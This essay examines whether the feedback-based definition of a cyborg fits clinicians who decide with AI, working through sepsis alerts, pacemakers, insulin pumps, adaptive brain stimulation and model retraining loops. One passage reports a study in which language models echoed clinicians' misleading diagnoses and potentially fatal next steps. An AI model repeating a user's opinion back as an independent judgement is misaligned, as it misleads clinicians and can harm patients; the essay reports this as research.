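# Whether the feedback definition of a cyborg fits people who make decisions with AI

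## The cyborg idea, feedback and decisions made with AI

A cyborg, or cybernetic organism, is a living being that functions together with an artificial part. *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) coined the word in a proposal for long space flights, and writers have since applied it to anyone from a patient with a pacemaker to nearly the whole population. Encyclopedias now define a cyborg more narrowly, as an organism with a restored function or enhanced abilities due to the integration of an artificial component that relies on feedback. The usual example is a heart pacemaker. But the definition does not mention surgery, which raises the question of whether it also fits people who have no implant but make decisions with the help of an artificial intelligence model.

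A hospital doctor might see a message on her screen warning that one of her patients may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She had not suspected an infection, but after reading the chart and examining the patient, she agrees with the warning and orders antibiotics. Hospitals already use programs that give such warnings. One is the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and the company Bayesian Health sells. According to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality*, it has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and runs in dozens of hospitals. Scientific American reports that in an earlier evaluation, about 2,000 doctors and nurses at five sites used it over two years in more than 760,000 patient encounters.

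Much about this case seems to fit the definition. The software is artificial, the doctor may well catch sepsis sooner with it, and information passes from one to the other. It is less clear whether the software counts as integrated with her, or whether anything in the arrangement counts as feedback.

### Feedback, loops and homeostasis

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns as input and changes what the system does next. The usual example is a thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it detects the difference and switches the heating on. The heating warms the room, and when the thermostat no longer detects a difference, it switches the heating off. Engineers call this a closed loop because the device acts on information about its own effects. A heater on a timer that runs from six to eight every morning is an open loop. It runs for the same two hours in January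 and June because it receives no information about the room's temperature.

A simple controller takes a reference value *r* and a measured value *y*, computes the error *e* = *r* − *y*, and sets its action *u* according to *e*. The action changes *y*, and the controller then computes the error again. The timer also produces an action *u*, but it does so without computing an error.

A system can have a sensor without having a feedback loop. A street lamp that comes on at dusk responds to daylight, but if its sensor faces the sky, the lamp's own light never changes the reading. The distinction between taking in data and getting feedback matters a good deal for AI models, which take in large amounts of data that may or may not reflect their own earlier outputs.

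Homeostasis, the automatic correction that keeps a bodily quantity such as blood pressure near a set value, is a special case of the closed loop. Clynes and Kline describe how the autonomic nervous system and the endocrine glands together maintain the many balances on which a person's life depends, without conscious control, although conscious effort can influence them. Feedback in general need not be automatic or corrective. When a microphone stands too close to its loudspeaker, the output returns as input and causes a howl. The blog post *A network of constant interactions and communications* recounts that Norbert Wiener, who coined the term "cybernetics" in 1948 for the study of communication and control, took it from the Greek for "steersman". A steersman is a conscious part of a closed loop, turning the wheel, seeing how the ship's heading changes, and correcting it.

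### From a patient's record to a treatment

A decision pipeline is the series of steps from data, through a model's output and a person's judgement, to an action. In the doctor's case, the data TREWS uses are the patient's medical history, current symptoms and laboratory results, according to the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*. The model combines these data, and the program sends an alert if they indicate a risk of sepsis. A doctor or nurse then evaluates the alert and decides whether to treat the patient. A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, warning, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person.

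When a hospital uses AI to detect sepsis, the clinician's judgment also affects the decision. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, staff evaluated almost 90% of the program's alerts, more than half of them within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians did not confirm what the software had flagged in roughly six out of ten evaluated cases, so a description of the process should treat the model's output and the hospital's decision as separate events.

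Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which discusses this result, cautions that nobody randomised how clinicians responded. Patients whose alerts got a quick answer may have differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed. Even at face value, the figure reflects a warning combined with a prompt human response, so it does not isolate what the model contributed.

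Some decisions made with AI involve more than one person. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised quality improvement project with 598 emergency patients, in which an early warning flag in the electronic record came with an automatic notice to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. If this arrangement includes a cyborg, we would have to decide whether it is one of the two professionals, and which one, or both.

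The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This is called keeping the "clinician in the loop", which can be misleading. The phrase comes from engineering, as BMJ Future Health (2026) notes, but here it describes the clinician's position between the output and the treatment. A pipeline with a clinician in that position can still be an open loop. The loop is closed only if the effects of the treatment or the alert get back to the model or the doctor and change what either does next.

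### The proposal of 1960

Clynes and Kline argued that people should alter their own bodily functions to suit space. The obvious alternative was to enclose astronauts in a small piece of the Earth's environment, but they thought this dangerous because the enclosure could easily fail. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along in order to live on land. A sufficiently clever fish with a good laboratory would instead design an instrument that let it breathe air. They thought people could begin adapting to space in a similar way, using drugs and devices, without any change to heredity.

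The homeostatic functions mattered most, because evolution has set them for terrestrial conditions. "Cyborgs and Space" therefore proposed the term "Cyborg" for the "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". "Exogenous" means coming from outside the organism, and the complex is the organism together with the devices it has incorporated. Organism and device must form one homeostatic system, so the device has to help regulate the body as nerves and glands already do. This regulation must run "without the benefit of consciousness", because it could not otherwise cooperate with the body's own controls, which are also unconscious.

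The Cyborg's purpose is a further reason for the last requirement. Clynes and Kline thought that an astronaut who had to keep checking things and making adjustments just to stay alive would become "a slave to the machine". They wanted automatic systems to take over this upkeep and leave the astronaut free to explore and think. The sepsis alert does nearly the opposite, since it interrupts a doctor and takes up her attention.

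The paper proposed using modest hardware, such as a capsule S. Rose had designed that used osmotic pressure to inject a drug slowly and continuously, in amounts as small as 0.01 ml a day for 200 days. It includes a photograph of a rat with one of these capsules under its skin. The capsule could be joined to sensors and a controller to form a continuous control loop, for instance to regulate blood pressure. Another version would have detected radiation and injected protective drugs in proportion to the amount detected.

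However, some of the paper's proposals do not meet its own definition of a cyborg. Clynes and Kline also suggested stimulants that would let a crew manage on a few hours' sleep a day, and temporarily draining fluid from the inner ear to prevent disorientation. Neither measure involves a device that senses or corrects anything. For psychosis, they admitted that no complete self-regulating mechanism was yet possible, and wanted a crewmate or someone on Earth to be able to trigger the medication. Read strictly, the definition covered only part of the programme that introduced it, which may help explain why people soon used the word more loosely.

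### Later definitions

Clynes, one of the two inventors of the word "cyborg", himself helped to loosen the original idea. Ashley Dunn's *New York Times* column of February 1997, which Carder-Russell (1997), in *MEDIA*, copied to a mailing list, identifies the link to functions below the conscious level as the key concept of the 1960 paper. Dunn reports that Clynes took a much broader view and would count even a person on a bicycle as a cyborg, because machine and rider work in such close connection. A bicycle is outside the body and does not regulate unconscious functions such as blood pressure, so Clynes evidently did not require the machine to be part of the body. Only the close feedback between person and machine remains from the original idea. The rider shifts her weight, the bicycle leans, and she feels the lean and corrects it.

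The encyclopedic definition, which encyclopedia editors credit to Joseph Carvalko's book *The Techno-human Shell* (2012), keeps the requirement for some sort of feedback but drops homeostasis and any mention of consciousness. Clynes and Kline were thinking of healthy astronauts, but this definition also includes the restoration of lost function, so it covers the cardiac patient. The component must be integrated, but not necessarily under the skin, since the usual examples include prostheses and, in some cases, wearable technology, as well as implants and artificial organs.

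Woodrow Barfield defines a cyborg more strictly. In the interview *Cyber-Humans* (Weng and Barfield, 2016), he concedes that people disagree about the definition, and says that many would accept anyone with a mechanical or electronic device that aids or sustains their physical and mental functioning. He also requires closed-loop feedback and integrated technology that can compute, because prostheses are becoming part of the body and engineers can model them with control theory. *Law, Cyborgs, and Technologically Enhanced Brains* (Barfield and Williams, 2017) defines a "cyborg prosthesis" in the same way, and adds that the device is upgradeable. It gives little weight to the Cheetah running blade, a prosthetic leg that attaches externally and does not compute. A companion paper, *Cyborgs and Enhancement Technology* (Barfield and Williams, 2017), also excludes smartphones, as well as performance-enhancing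 drugs, even though much of the 1960 proposal consisted of pharmacology.

That companion paper describes a case in which it is hard to say whether the loop is closed. Surgeons implant a chip in the motor cortex of a paralysed patient. The chip picks up brain signals as he imagines moving his hand, a computer decodes them, and electrodes on his forearm make the muscles move. Barfield and Williams treat this as cyborg technology, but they say researchers still have to close the feedback loop by sending a signal from the body back to the brain so that the patient can feel the movement. The patient already gets some feedback if he watches his hand. Whether that is enough depends on whether the loop has to run through the device or may run through a person's ordinary senses. The same question applies to a doctor who reads an alert on a screen.

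The broad cultural use of the word "cyborg" goes back to Donna Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto*. She calls the cyborg "a hybrid of machine and organism" and concludes that by the late twentieth century "we are cyborgs". She presents the essay as an ironic political myth in the service of socialist feminism. She bases her claim on the erosion of certain boundaries, above all between human and animal and between organism and machine, rather than on a count of implants. In *We Are Borg*, Gunkel (2000) traces the word from Clynes and Kline to Haraway, and quotes her later remark that she would now be much more careful about who counts as "we".

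Other writers took the broad definition literally. In a passage collected in Landow's *Cyborg*, Chris Hables Gray and two co-authors say that anyone with an artificial limb is technically a cyborg, and so is anyone who has had an immunisation or takes a psychiatric drug. In another, Katherine Hayles repeats an estimate that about 10% of the US population were cyborgs in the technical sense. She adds a much larger group of "metaphoric cyborgs", whose occupations join them to machines, such as a neurosurgeon who operates guided by a fibre-optic microscope. This surgeon is similar to the doctor with the sepsis alert, but by using the word "metaphoric", Hayles puts the surgeon in a different class from the patient with the pacemaker.

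Recent writing on AI draws on the looser tradition. Cabitza et al. (2025) coin "cybork", from "cyborg" and "work", for work that people accomplish with machines, and locate the intelligence of AI in the situation where it is used. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, describes a 2025 framework from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which "cyborg" means a tight and largely indiscriminate fusion with AI, and "centaur" means deliberately delegating selected tasks to it. "Cyborg" here refers to a style of working that the framework discourages in trainees, and its definition does not involve feedback.

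The table sets out what each definition requires.

| Definition | Body boundary | Feedback | Computation | Unconscious operation | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clynes and Kline | Yes: the organism incorporates the device | Yes, homeostatic | No | Yes | Adaptation to a new environment |
| Encyclopedic | Integration, which can include wearables | Yes, of any sort | No | No | Enhancement or restored function |
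| Barfield, in Weng and Barfield | Yes: worn on or implanted in the body | Yes, closed-loop | Yes | No | Expected, beyond current abilities |
| Cultural, after Haraway | No | No | No | No | No |

### The version under test

The sections that follow test the encyclopedic definition. Written out as separate conditions, it comes to this:

1. There is a living organism.
2. There is an artificial component.
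3. The component is integrated with the organism.
4. The component relies on feedback.
5. Because of this integration, the organism has regained a lost function or has enhanced abilities.

This definition is referred to below as the feedback criterion. The choice of definition matters because the others would settle the doctor's case with almost no examination of it. She does not meet the 1960 definition, because she considers the warning consciously and the software regulates nothing in her body. Under Barfield's definition, she has a component that computes, but it runs on the hospital's computers and nobody wears it. She meets the cultural definition, but so does a colleague who ignores every alert, so the result is no use for understanding decisions made with AI. These verdicts are inferences from the wording of the definitions, none of which was originally applied to a doctor with a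 decision support system.

Under the feedback criterion, the answer depends on how the arrangement works. The first two conditions clearly hold. Whether the fifth holds is an empirical question, and the answer can differ for two products used at the same point in the same pipeline. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports an external validation of another widely used sepsis model across 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of cases, and only 12% of its positive results were correct. A doctor might gain little from that model, however closely she worked with it.

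The third and fourth conditions are harder to apply because their main terms are vague. "Integrated" could require physical attachment, or only that the doctor's work regularly depends on the software. "Relies on feedback" is even vaguer. If it covers any model that receives new data about a patient, it also covers the street lamp. A stricter reading would require the data to reflect the effects of the component's own earlier outputs.

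## The feedback criterion tested on medical devices

Medical devices are useful test cases for the feedback criterion because engineers know how they work and most people already have an opinion about whether some of them make the user a cyborg. We would have reason to doubt the criterion if it excluded the pacemaker, the usual example of a cyborg device, or included an artificial hip. No published work seems to apply the criterion to devices one by one, so the verdicts below are inferences from how each device works.

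### The four conditions

The criterion has five conditions, or four if we count the artificial component and its integration as one. It requires a living organism, an integrated artificial component, a restored or enhanced function, and reliance on feedback.

The requirement for a living organism is fairly easy to apply. Patients and laboratory rats meet it, but a robot with no living parts does not.

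"Integrated" is much vaguer. On the narrowest reading, the component has to be inside the body. On a wider reading, the person only has to wear it or be attached to it. On the widest, it only has to play a regular part in something the person could not do as well without it. A pacemaker satisfies all of these readings, and a white cane only the widest. The definition also gives no minimum duration. A patient may be attached to an infusion pump for two hours during surgery, which is integration of a sort, though hardly what most people mean by the word.

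Whether a device restores or enhances a function depends on what it is compared with. A patient may be much better off with a new brain stimulator than with none, but worse off than he was with the old model. The definition is about what the organism can do, so the natural comparison is with the same person without any device.

"Relies on feedback" could mean that the component would be useless without feedback, or only that it uses feedback in normal operation. The stronger reading would exclude the pacemaker, the definition's standard example, because a pacemaker that could no longer sense the heart but kept pulsing at a fixed rate would still keep many patients alive. The weaker reading also agrees with engineering usage. LibreTexts' *Introduction* describes a feedback control system as one in which "at least part of the information" used to change the output comes from measurements of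 that output.

The definition also leaves open whether the loop may run through the person's senses and decisions, as it does when the paralysed patient with the brain chip watches his hand. Several of the disputed cases depend on the answer.

### A blood pressure controller in numbers

Clynes and Kline described one device in enough detail to analyse, a controller for blood pressure. It would sense an astronaut's systolic pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat) and compare it with a reference value suited to conditions in space. The difference would control the dose of a drug that raises or lowers the pressure. They gave no figures, but some are easy to supply.

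Suppose the reference value *r* is 120 mmHg, and some disturbance *d* would lower the pressure by 20 mmHg if nothing corrected it. The error *e* is again *r* − *y*, with *y* now the measured pressure. In the simplest design, proportional control, the dose is the error multiplied by a constant *K*, called the gain. If we measure the dose by how many mmHg it adds, the pressure settles at *y* = *r* − *d* + *Ke*. Putting this into the formula for the error gives *e* = *d* − *Ke*, and therefore

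*e* = *d* / (1 + *K*)

With a gain of 4, the disturbance of 20 mmHg leaves an error of 20/5 = 4 mmHg. The pressure settles at 116 mmHg, where the remaining error produces a dose that raises the pressure by 16 mmHg, just enough to hold it there. A fixed infusion delivers the same amount of drug before and after the disturbance, so the whole error of 20 mmHg remains and the pressure stays at 100 mmHg.

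Proportional control never removes the error completely, because without an error there would be no extra dose. A gain of 9 would still leave 2 mmHg. Dynamics and Control's *First-order system with proportional control* derives the same fraction, 1/(*K* + 1), for a controller that follows a change in its set point, and notes that it does not depend on how quickly the process responds. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a textbook on feedback, designers can remove the remaining error by adding integral action, which keeps changing the dose as long as any error remains. They cannot simply keep raising the gain, because badly designed feedback makes a system unstable. A drug takes time to act, and a controller with very high gain could give the astronaut far too much before his pressure had responded to the first dose.

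The human body has a controller of this kind, the arterial baroreflex. When blood pressure falls, sensors in the walls of the large arteries detect the change, and the sympathetic nerves narrow the blood vessels and speed up the heart. Yamasaki, Sato and colleagues estimated the gain of this reflex in seven healthy men on a tilting bed in *Analytic and Integrative Framework for Understanding Human Sympathetic Arterial Baroreflex Function* (2021). They used the same formula, in which the reflex reduces a disturbance to 1/(1 + gain) of its size. The gain was 5.62 when the men lay flat and 3.75 when the bed tilted them 15 degrees head-up, so the example's gain of 4 is realistic. The tilt lowered the men's pressure by about 6 mmHg, and the researchers estimated that it would have fallen by 24 mmHg without the reflex.

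A spinal cord injury can cut this loop. In *An implantable system to restore hemodynamic stability after spinal cord injury*, Phillips, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested six people whose injuries had left them with severe drops in blood pressure. When the researchers tilted them upright, their systolic pressure fell by an average of 50 mmHg within three minutes, and none could stay upright for the whole test.

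### The rat without a sensor

Clynes and Kline thought their controller was possible with the technology of 1960, but the rat in their photograph, which the caption calls "one of the first Cyborgs", did not have one. Its Rose capsule was an osmotic pump with no sensor, so it would have gone on delivering the same dose if the rat's blood pressure had fallen by 20 mmHg.

The rat therefore fails the feedback criterion, and it also seems to fail the definition printed on the same page, which requires a self-regulating system. The rat's own organs do regulate themselves and react to the drug, but if that made the rat and pump together a homeostatic system, a patient who had just had an injection would be one too. The caption more likely refers to what the pump was meant to become.

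In much later experiments, rats did meet the criterion. Phillips and colleagues describe one of their earlier systems, which electrically stimulates the spinal cord and adjusts the strength of the stimulation in real time to regulate blood pressure. It kept blood pressure stable in rats and monkeys with spinal cord injuries, and in two human participants.

### A two-way test for feedback

It is not always as obvious as it is with the osmotic pump whether a loop is closed. FBSwiki defines feedback as the interaction of two or more systems connected so that each influences the other, and this suggests a practical test for any two parts, A and B:

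1. Change A's output, keeping everything else as steady as possible, and see whether B's next output changes.
2. Change B's output, and see whether A's next output changes.

There is feedback between two parts only if each affects the other. A street lamp that responds to dusk does not meet this criterion, because the lamp has no effect on when dusk falls.

Yamasaki and colleagues measured this feedback in the body. When they tilted the men by 15 degrees, average blood pressure fell from 87 to 79 mmHg, and blood norepinephrine, their measure of nerve activity, rose from 92 to 129 picograms per millilitre. So a change in pressure changed the nerves' output. They then gave the men a drug that blocks the nerve signals. While the men lay flat, norepinephrine fell to 47 and pressure to 61, so a change in the nerves' output also changed the pressure. When the researchers tilted the men again with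 the drug still running, pressure fell by another 15 mmHg and norepinephrine did not rise, as one would expect once the loop is open.

Intervening in this way, rather than only recording, is important because each signal in a closed loop is partly a cause and partly an effect of the other, so a correlation between them mixes the two directions. *Closed-Loop Identification of Baroreflex Properties in the Frequency Domain* explains this problem mathematically for blood pressure. Random variation in the nerves feeds back into the pressure, so an analysis that treats the pressure purely as an input gets the reflex wrong.

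Kamada, Mannoji and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated microgravity exposure markedly attenuates the baroreflex total loop gain*, avoided the difficulty by opening the loop surgically. They sealed off the pressure sensors in the necks of anaesthetised rats from the rest of the circulation. They then used a pump to raise the pressure there in steps from 60 to 180 mmHg, and recorded how the nerves and the rest of the body responded. The gain was 1.1 in nine normal rats and 0.3 in seven rats that had spent two weeks suspended with their hind legs off the floor, which imitates weightlessness. By the formula above, a disturbance of 30 mmHg would leave an error of about 14 mmHg in the normal rats and 23 mmHg in the others. The weaker reflex may help explain why 15 to 60% of returning astronauts feel dizzy or faint when they stand up.

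Anyone using the test has to specify which two parts are involved and over what period. A pacemaker responds to the heart within about a second. A clinic may reset a patient's brain stimulator months after the last visit, which is also feedback, but through a loop that includes the clinic. A microphone and loudspeaker howling from feedback would also pass, so the test does not show whether a loop is beneficial.

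### How the devices come out

The table shows how the four conditions apply to the main examples. The third column shows whether each device forms a closed loop with the body without a person making any decision.

| Device | Position | Loop without a person's decision | Loop through a person | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand pacemaker | Inside the body | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automated insulin delivery | Worn, partly under the skin | Yes | Partly | Yes, if wearables count |
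| Adaptive deep brain stimulation | Inside the body | Yes | Only through the clinic | Yes, where it helps |
| Hip replacement | Inside the body | No | Only incidentally | No |
| Payment chip | Inside the body | No | No | No |
| White cane | In the hand | No | Yes | Only on the widest reading |
| Smartphone | Carried | Rarely | In some uses | Only on the widest reading, and only in those uses |

A demand pacemaker senses the heart's electrical activity and sends a pulse only if no natural beat comes within a set interval. The pulse makes the heart contract, which affects when the next natural beat can come, so the device passes the two-way test. An older type of pacemaker pulses at a fixed rate whatever the heart does. It may keep the patient alive just as well, but it is an open loop, so under the feedback criterion the patient is not a cyborg.

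In automated insulin delivery, a sensor just under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program compares the reading with a target, and a pump changes the dose of insulin. The insulin lowers glucose, which changes later readings. Many systems still ask the user to enter the carbohydrates in a meal, because insulin works too slowly to deal with a large meal once glucose has risen. The pump is usually outside the body, so whether the user counts as a cyborg depends on whether "integrated" includes something a person wears.

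Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes in the brain. The conventional version stimulates continuously. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) classes it as open-loop because it does not respond to fluctuations in the patient's brain activity. The adaptive version responds to these fluctuations. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the device usually tracks beta waves, oscillations of 13 to 30 Hz that accompany slow and rigid movement. When these waves grow too strong, the device raises the current to suppress them, then lowers it again. One type uses a single threshold and reacts to bursts longer than half a second. Another uses two thresholds and adjusts the current over several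 minutes.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved an adaptive feature for Medtronic's stimulators on 20 February 2025, according to *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026). It is not yet clear that closing the loop improves treatment. The largest home trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who already had continuous stimulation. The researchers excluded from the analysis about a third of them, who could not tolerate the adaptive mode or whose brain signals were too poor. With two thresholds, patients gained an average of about 1.4 hours a day in which they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. But results varied widely, and 22 patients did better than on continuous stimulation while 13 did worse. With a single threshold, 13 did better and 16 did worse. Koeglsperger and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown adaptive stimulation to be clearly better,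 and that continuous stimulation should remain the default for patients without a reliable signal. In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, six of eight patients chose to stay on the adaptive mode, though they knew which mode they were getting.

A patient's account, Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), describes a loop that worked badly. Its author had long promoted the technology, but his device dropped the current to the lowest permitted level when it failed to detect a strong enough beta signal. That level suited him only when he was asleep. Over several weeks he moved more slowly, slurred his speech more and fell a few times. He then switched back to continuous stimulation.

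The switch turned a closed loop into an open one but left the same electrodes in his brain. If the criterion requires a loop between the device and the body, he stopped being a cyborg by changing a setting, and he expected to function better as a result. This is odd but not contradictory, because the definition requires the organism to benefit from a component that relies on feedback but doesn't require the feedback to cause the benefit.

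An artificial hip lies deep inside the body and restores the ability to walk. The walker adjusts to the hip, but the hip does not sense or adjust to anything. An influence should count in the two-way test only if it works as a signal and something adjusts its behaviour in response. The hip and the thigh bone do push on each other, but so do any two objects in contact, and the test would be worthless if that counted.

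The payment chips implanted in some people's hands fail the feedback criterion more clearly. Such a chip sends an identifying number when a card reader comes close. It exchanges signals with the reader but not with the body, and it would work equally well in a wallet. Implantation is therefore not sufficient to meet the criterion, as the hip and the rat of 1960 also show, nor is it necessary if we accept worn devices such as the insulin pump.

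The cochlear implant is a harder case. Barfield and Williams give it as an example of their "cyborg prosthesis", which must operate as a closed loop. They describe a microphone that picks up sound, a processor that turns it into electrical signals, and electrodes that deliver these to the auditory nerve. In this description the signal travels only toward the nerve, and nothing measures the nerve's response. The implant restores hearing, but there is no closed loop unless we include the wearer, who hears her own voice through the device and adjusts how she speaks.

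### Feedback that passes through a person

Hospitals have tried a non-implanted version of the 1960 blood pressure controller. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, reviewed six randomised trials with 215 patients. In each trial, a program used continuous blood pressure measurements to adjust the infusion of a drug that raises blood pressure, while clinicians adjusted it by hand for a comparison group. In the trials that measured time within the target pressure range, the program increased that time by about 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). Most trials were small and short, and the review found no significant difference in complications.

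The patients in the comparison group were also in a closed loop. A nurse read the monitor, changed the infusion and checked the monitor again. Her loop was slower and less regular than the program's, but it passes the two-way test because the patient's pressure changed what she did and her action changed the pressure. The artificial component used the feedback itself when the program controlled the pump, whereas under the nurse it only carried out her decisions. She was neither the patient nor part of the device.

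Sometimes the patient closes the feedback loop. With continuous stimulation, the patient who wrote the Tomorrow Edition account could make minor adjustments himself, which the adaptive mode did not allow. If he felt stiff, he could raise the current a little and notice whether he moved more easily. Leaving the adaptive mode replaced a loop between the device and his brain with a slower one that ran through his own experience and judgement. If that kind of feedback counts, he was still a cyborg after the switch.

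The white cane depends entirely on this sort of feedback. A blind person sweeps the cane, feels it strike a kerb, and changes her next step and her next sweep. Moving an obstacle would change her movement, and sweeping somewhere else would change what the cane transmits. The person and the street therefore form a loop under the two-way test, and the cane carries the signal between them. A walker arguably feels the ground through an artificial hip too, but the hip would still bear weight if no sensation came through it, while a cane that transmitted nothing would be almost useless for finding the way.

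Whether a smartphone meets the feedback criterion depends on what it is used for. As an alarm clock, it is an open loop because it rings at seven whether or not its owner is already awake. As a navigation aid, it forms a closed loop with the driver. She follows its directions, and if she misses a turn, it detects her new position and gives her another route. Barfield and Williams quote the US Chief Justice's remark in *Riley v. California* that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". The remark is about how constantly people carry phones, which is relevant to integration but not to feedback.

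If loops through a person's senses and decisions count, the criterion covers the cane user and the driver, as long as we also read "integrated" in its widest sense. But it is then hard to exclude a carpenter who watches the nail and corrects the next blow of her hammer. If such loops do not count, the criterion excludes everyone whose device only supplies information and leaves the action to them. The sepsis alert is one such device. It cannot give a patient antibiotics, so any loop from the alert through the patient's treatment and back must pass through a clinician.

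## Where feedback runs when a person decides with a model

The effects of a sepsis alert can feed back to the software or the doctor along four paths, which differ greatly in speed. Most research deals with one path at a time, so the division into four is an inference.

| Loop | Path | Time for one circuit | What closes it for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange within a case | Question, answer, revised question | Seconds or minutes | The program accepts a reply and answers differently because of it |
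| Through the patient | Alert, treatment, changed patient, new data, new score | Hours | The alert changes the treatment and the program scores the patient again |
| Retraining | Recorded outcomes change the model | Months or years | The developer updates the model on patients it has already affected |
| In the user | The doctor compares her judgement with the model's and judges later patients differently | Weeks to years | The doctor keeps seeing the model's output |

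### One score, or a conversation

Suppose the software raises an alert, and the doctor reads it, examines the patient and orders antibiotics. The alert has changed what she does, but so far nothing she has done has changed the alert. The influence runs in only one direction, so a score read once fails the two-way test and is an open loop, however accurate the score is. The same is true when a bank analyst reads one fraud score and freezes an account.

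Even a small reply can close the feedback loop. If the doctor dismisses the alert and the program then holds back further alerts about that patient for some hours, her response has changed its later output. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, allows much more feedback. The doctor can describe the patient, read a list of possible diagnoses, mention a heart murmur she had left out, and get a different list.

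Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what a doctor types can change a model's answers a great deal. They gave 61 published case records to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first listed diagnoses from the case description alone. It then received the same description with an expert clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which the model's list contained at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The correct diagnosis appeared 20.4 percentage points more often, but the clinician's list contained it, so some of that gain was repetition.

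The researchers also gave the models a clinician's list that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o, an older model, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Independent clinicians rated some of the misleading clinician's next steps as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%.

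Part of a model's answer to a doctor may be her own opinion repeated back to her. If she mentions that she suspects pneumonia and then finds pneumonia on the model's list of possible diagnoses, she may take it for an independent second opinion and become more confident than the evidence justifies.

That only happens if the answer affects her, and the effect may be modest. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians had AI information while deciding on fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. When they agreed with the AI, it was most often because it matched a plan they already had, and some said this made them more confident. Less often, clinicians who had not yet formed a plan adopted the AI's. In many other cases, they agreed with the information but denied that it had influenced them. An answer does not close the loop if it leaves the doctor's next question and next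 action unchanged, even in a long conversation.

### Through the patient and back

By two in the afternoon, the antibiotics and fluids may have begun to work. The patient's heart rate and temperature fall, and the new readings enter the record. If the program then calculates another score, part of its input results from its own earlier alert. The doctor may continue as planned if the score is lower, or call intensive care if it is higher. This loop resembles the blood pressure controller that Clynes and Kline described, with a doctor in place of the pump.

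The software is part of this loop only if it scores the patient again and its alert changed the treatment. A program that gives only one alert per hospital stay doesn't use the new readings. And if the doctor was about to order antibiotics anyway, the patient would have improved in the same way without the alert. Many alerts that clinicians do not confirm presumably change little about care. The same product can therefore be part of the loop for some patients on a ward but not others.

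The doctor has a feedback loop with the patient even without the software, like the nurse who adjusts an infusion by hand. A hospital could test whether the software adds anything to this loop by hiding the later scores from some doctors and checking whether their later decisions differ from those of doctors who see the scores.

The model's output can also return to the model without passing through the patient's body. Suppose the doctor orders a blood test because of the alert, and the model counts the order as a sign of sepsis. The score goes up before anyone has drawn the blood. Her suspicion came from the alert, but the model now uses it as new evidence. Whether this can happen depends on which inputs the developer chose.

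### Retraining on patients the model has affected

A hospital that uses a model for several years collects records of patients whose treatment the model influenced. If the developer retrains the model on those records, the training data will reflect the model's past effects, which can cause problems.

Suppose 100 patients share a certain pattern of test results, and 40 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. The original model, trained on records from before it was introduced, estimates their risk at 40%. The hospital's alert triggers above 30%, so the model flags all 100. Doctors treat them early, which halves the risk, and only 20 deteriorate. The developer then retrains the model on these records, and it now estimates the risk at 20%, which is below the threshold, so the alerts stop. Doctors no longer treat such patients early, and 40 of the next 100 deteriorate.

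Another round of retraining would bring the estimate back to 40%, and the alerts would return. The model would go on alternating between the two estimates, and both would be wrong whenever it used them, because 20 patients deteriorate when it predicts 40 and 40 deteriorate when it predicts 20. If *p* is the risk without treatment, *k* the fraction of that risk that remains with treatment, and *t* the threshold, this happens whenever

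*kp* ≤ *t* < *p*

In this example, the 30% threshold is at least 20% and below 40%. If the threshold were 15%, an estimate of 20% would still trigger the alert, and the patients would keep getting early treatment.

The example is exaggerated, since doctors recognise many cases of sepsis without an alert. But *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism, using an imagined model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. This example is hypothetical too, and does not show that retraining has made a sepsis alert worse in actual use.

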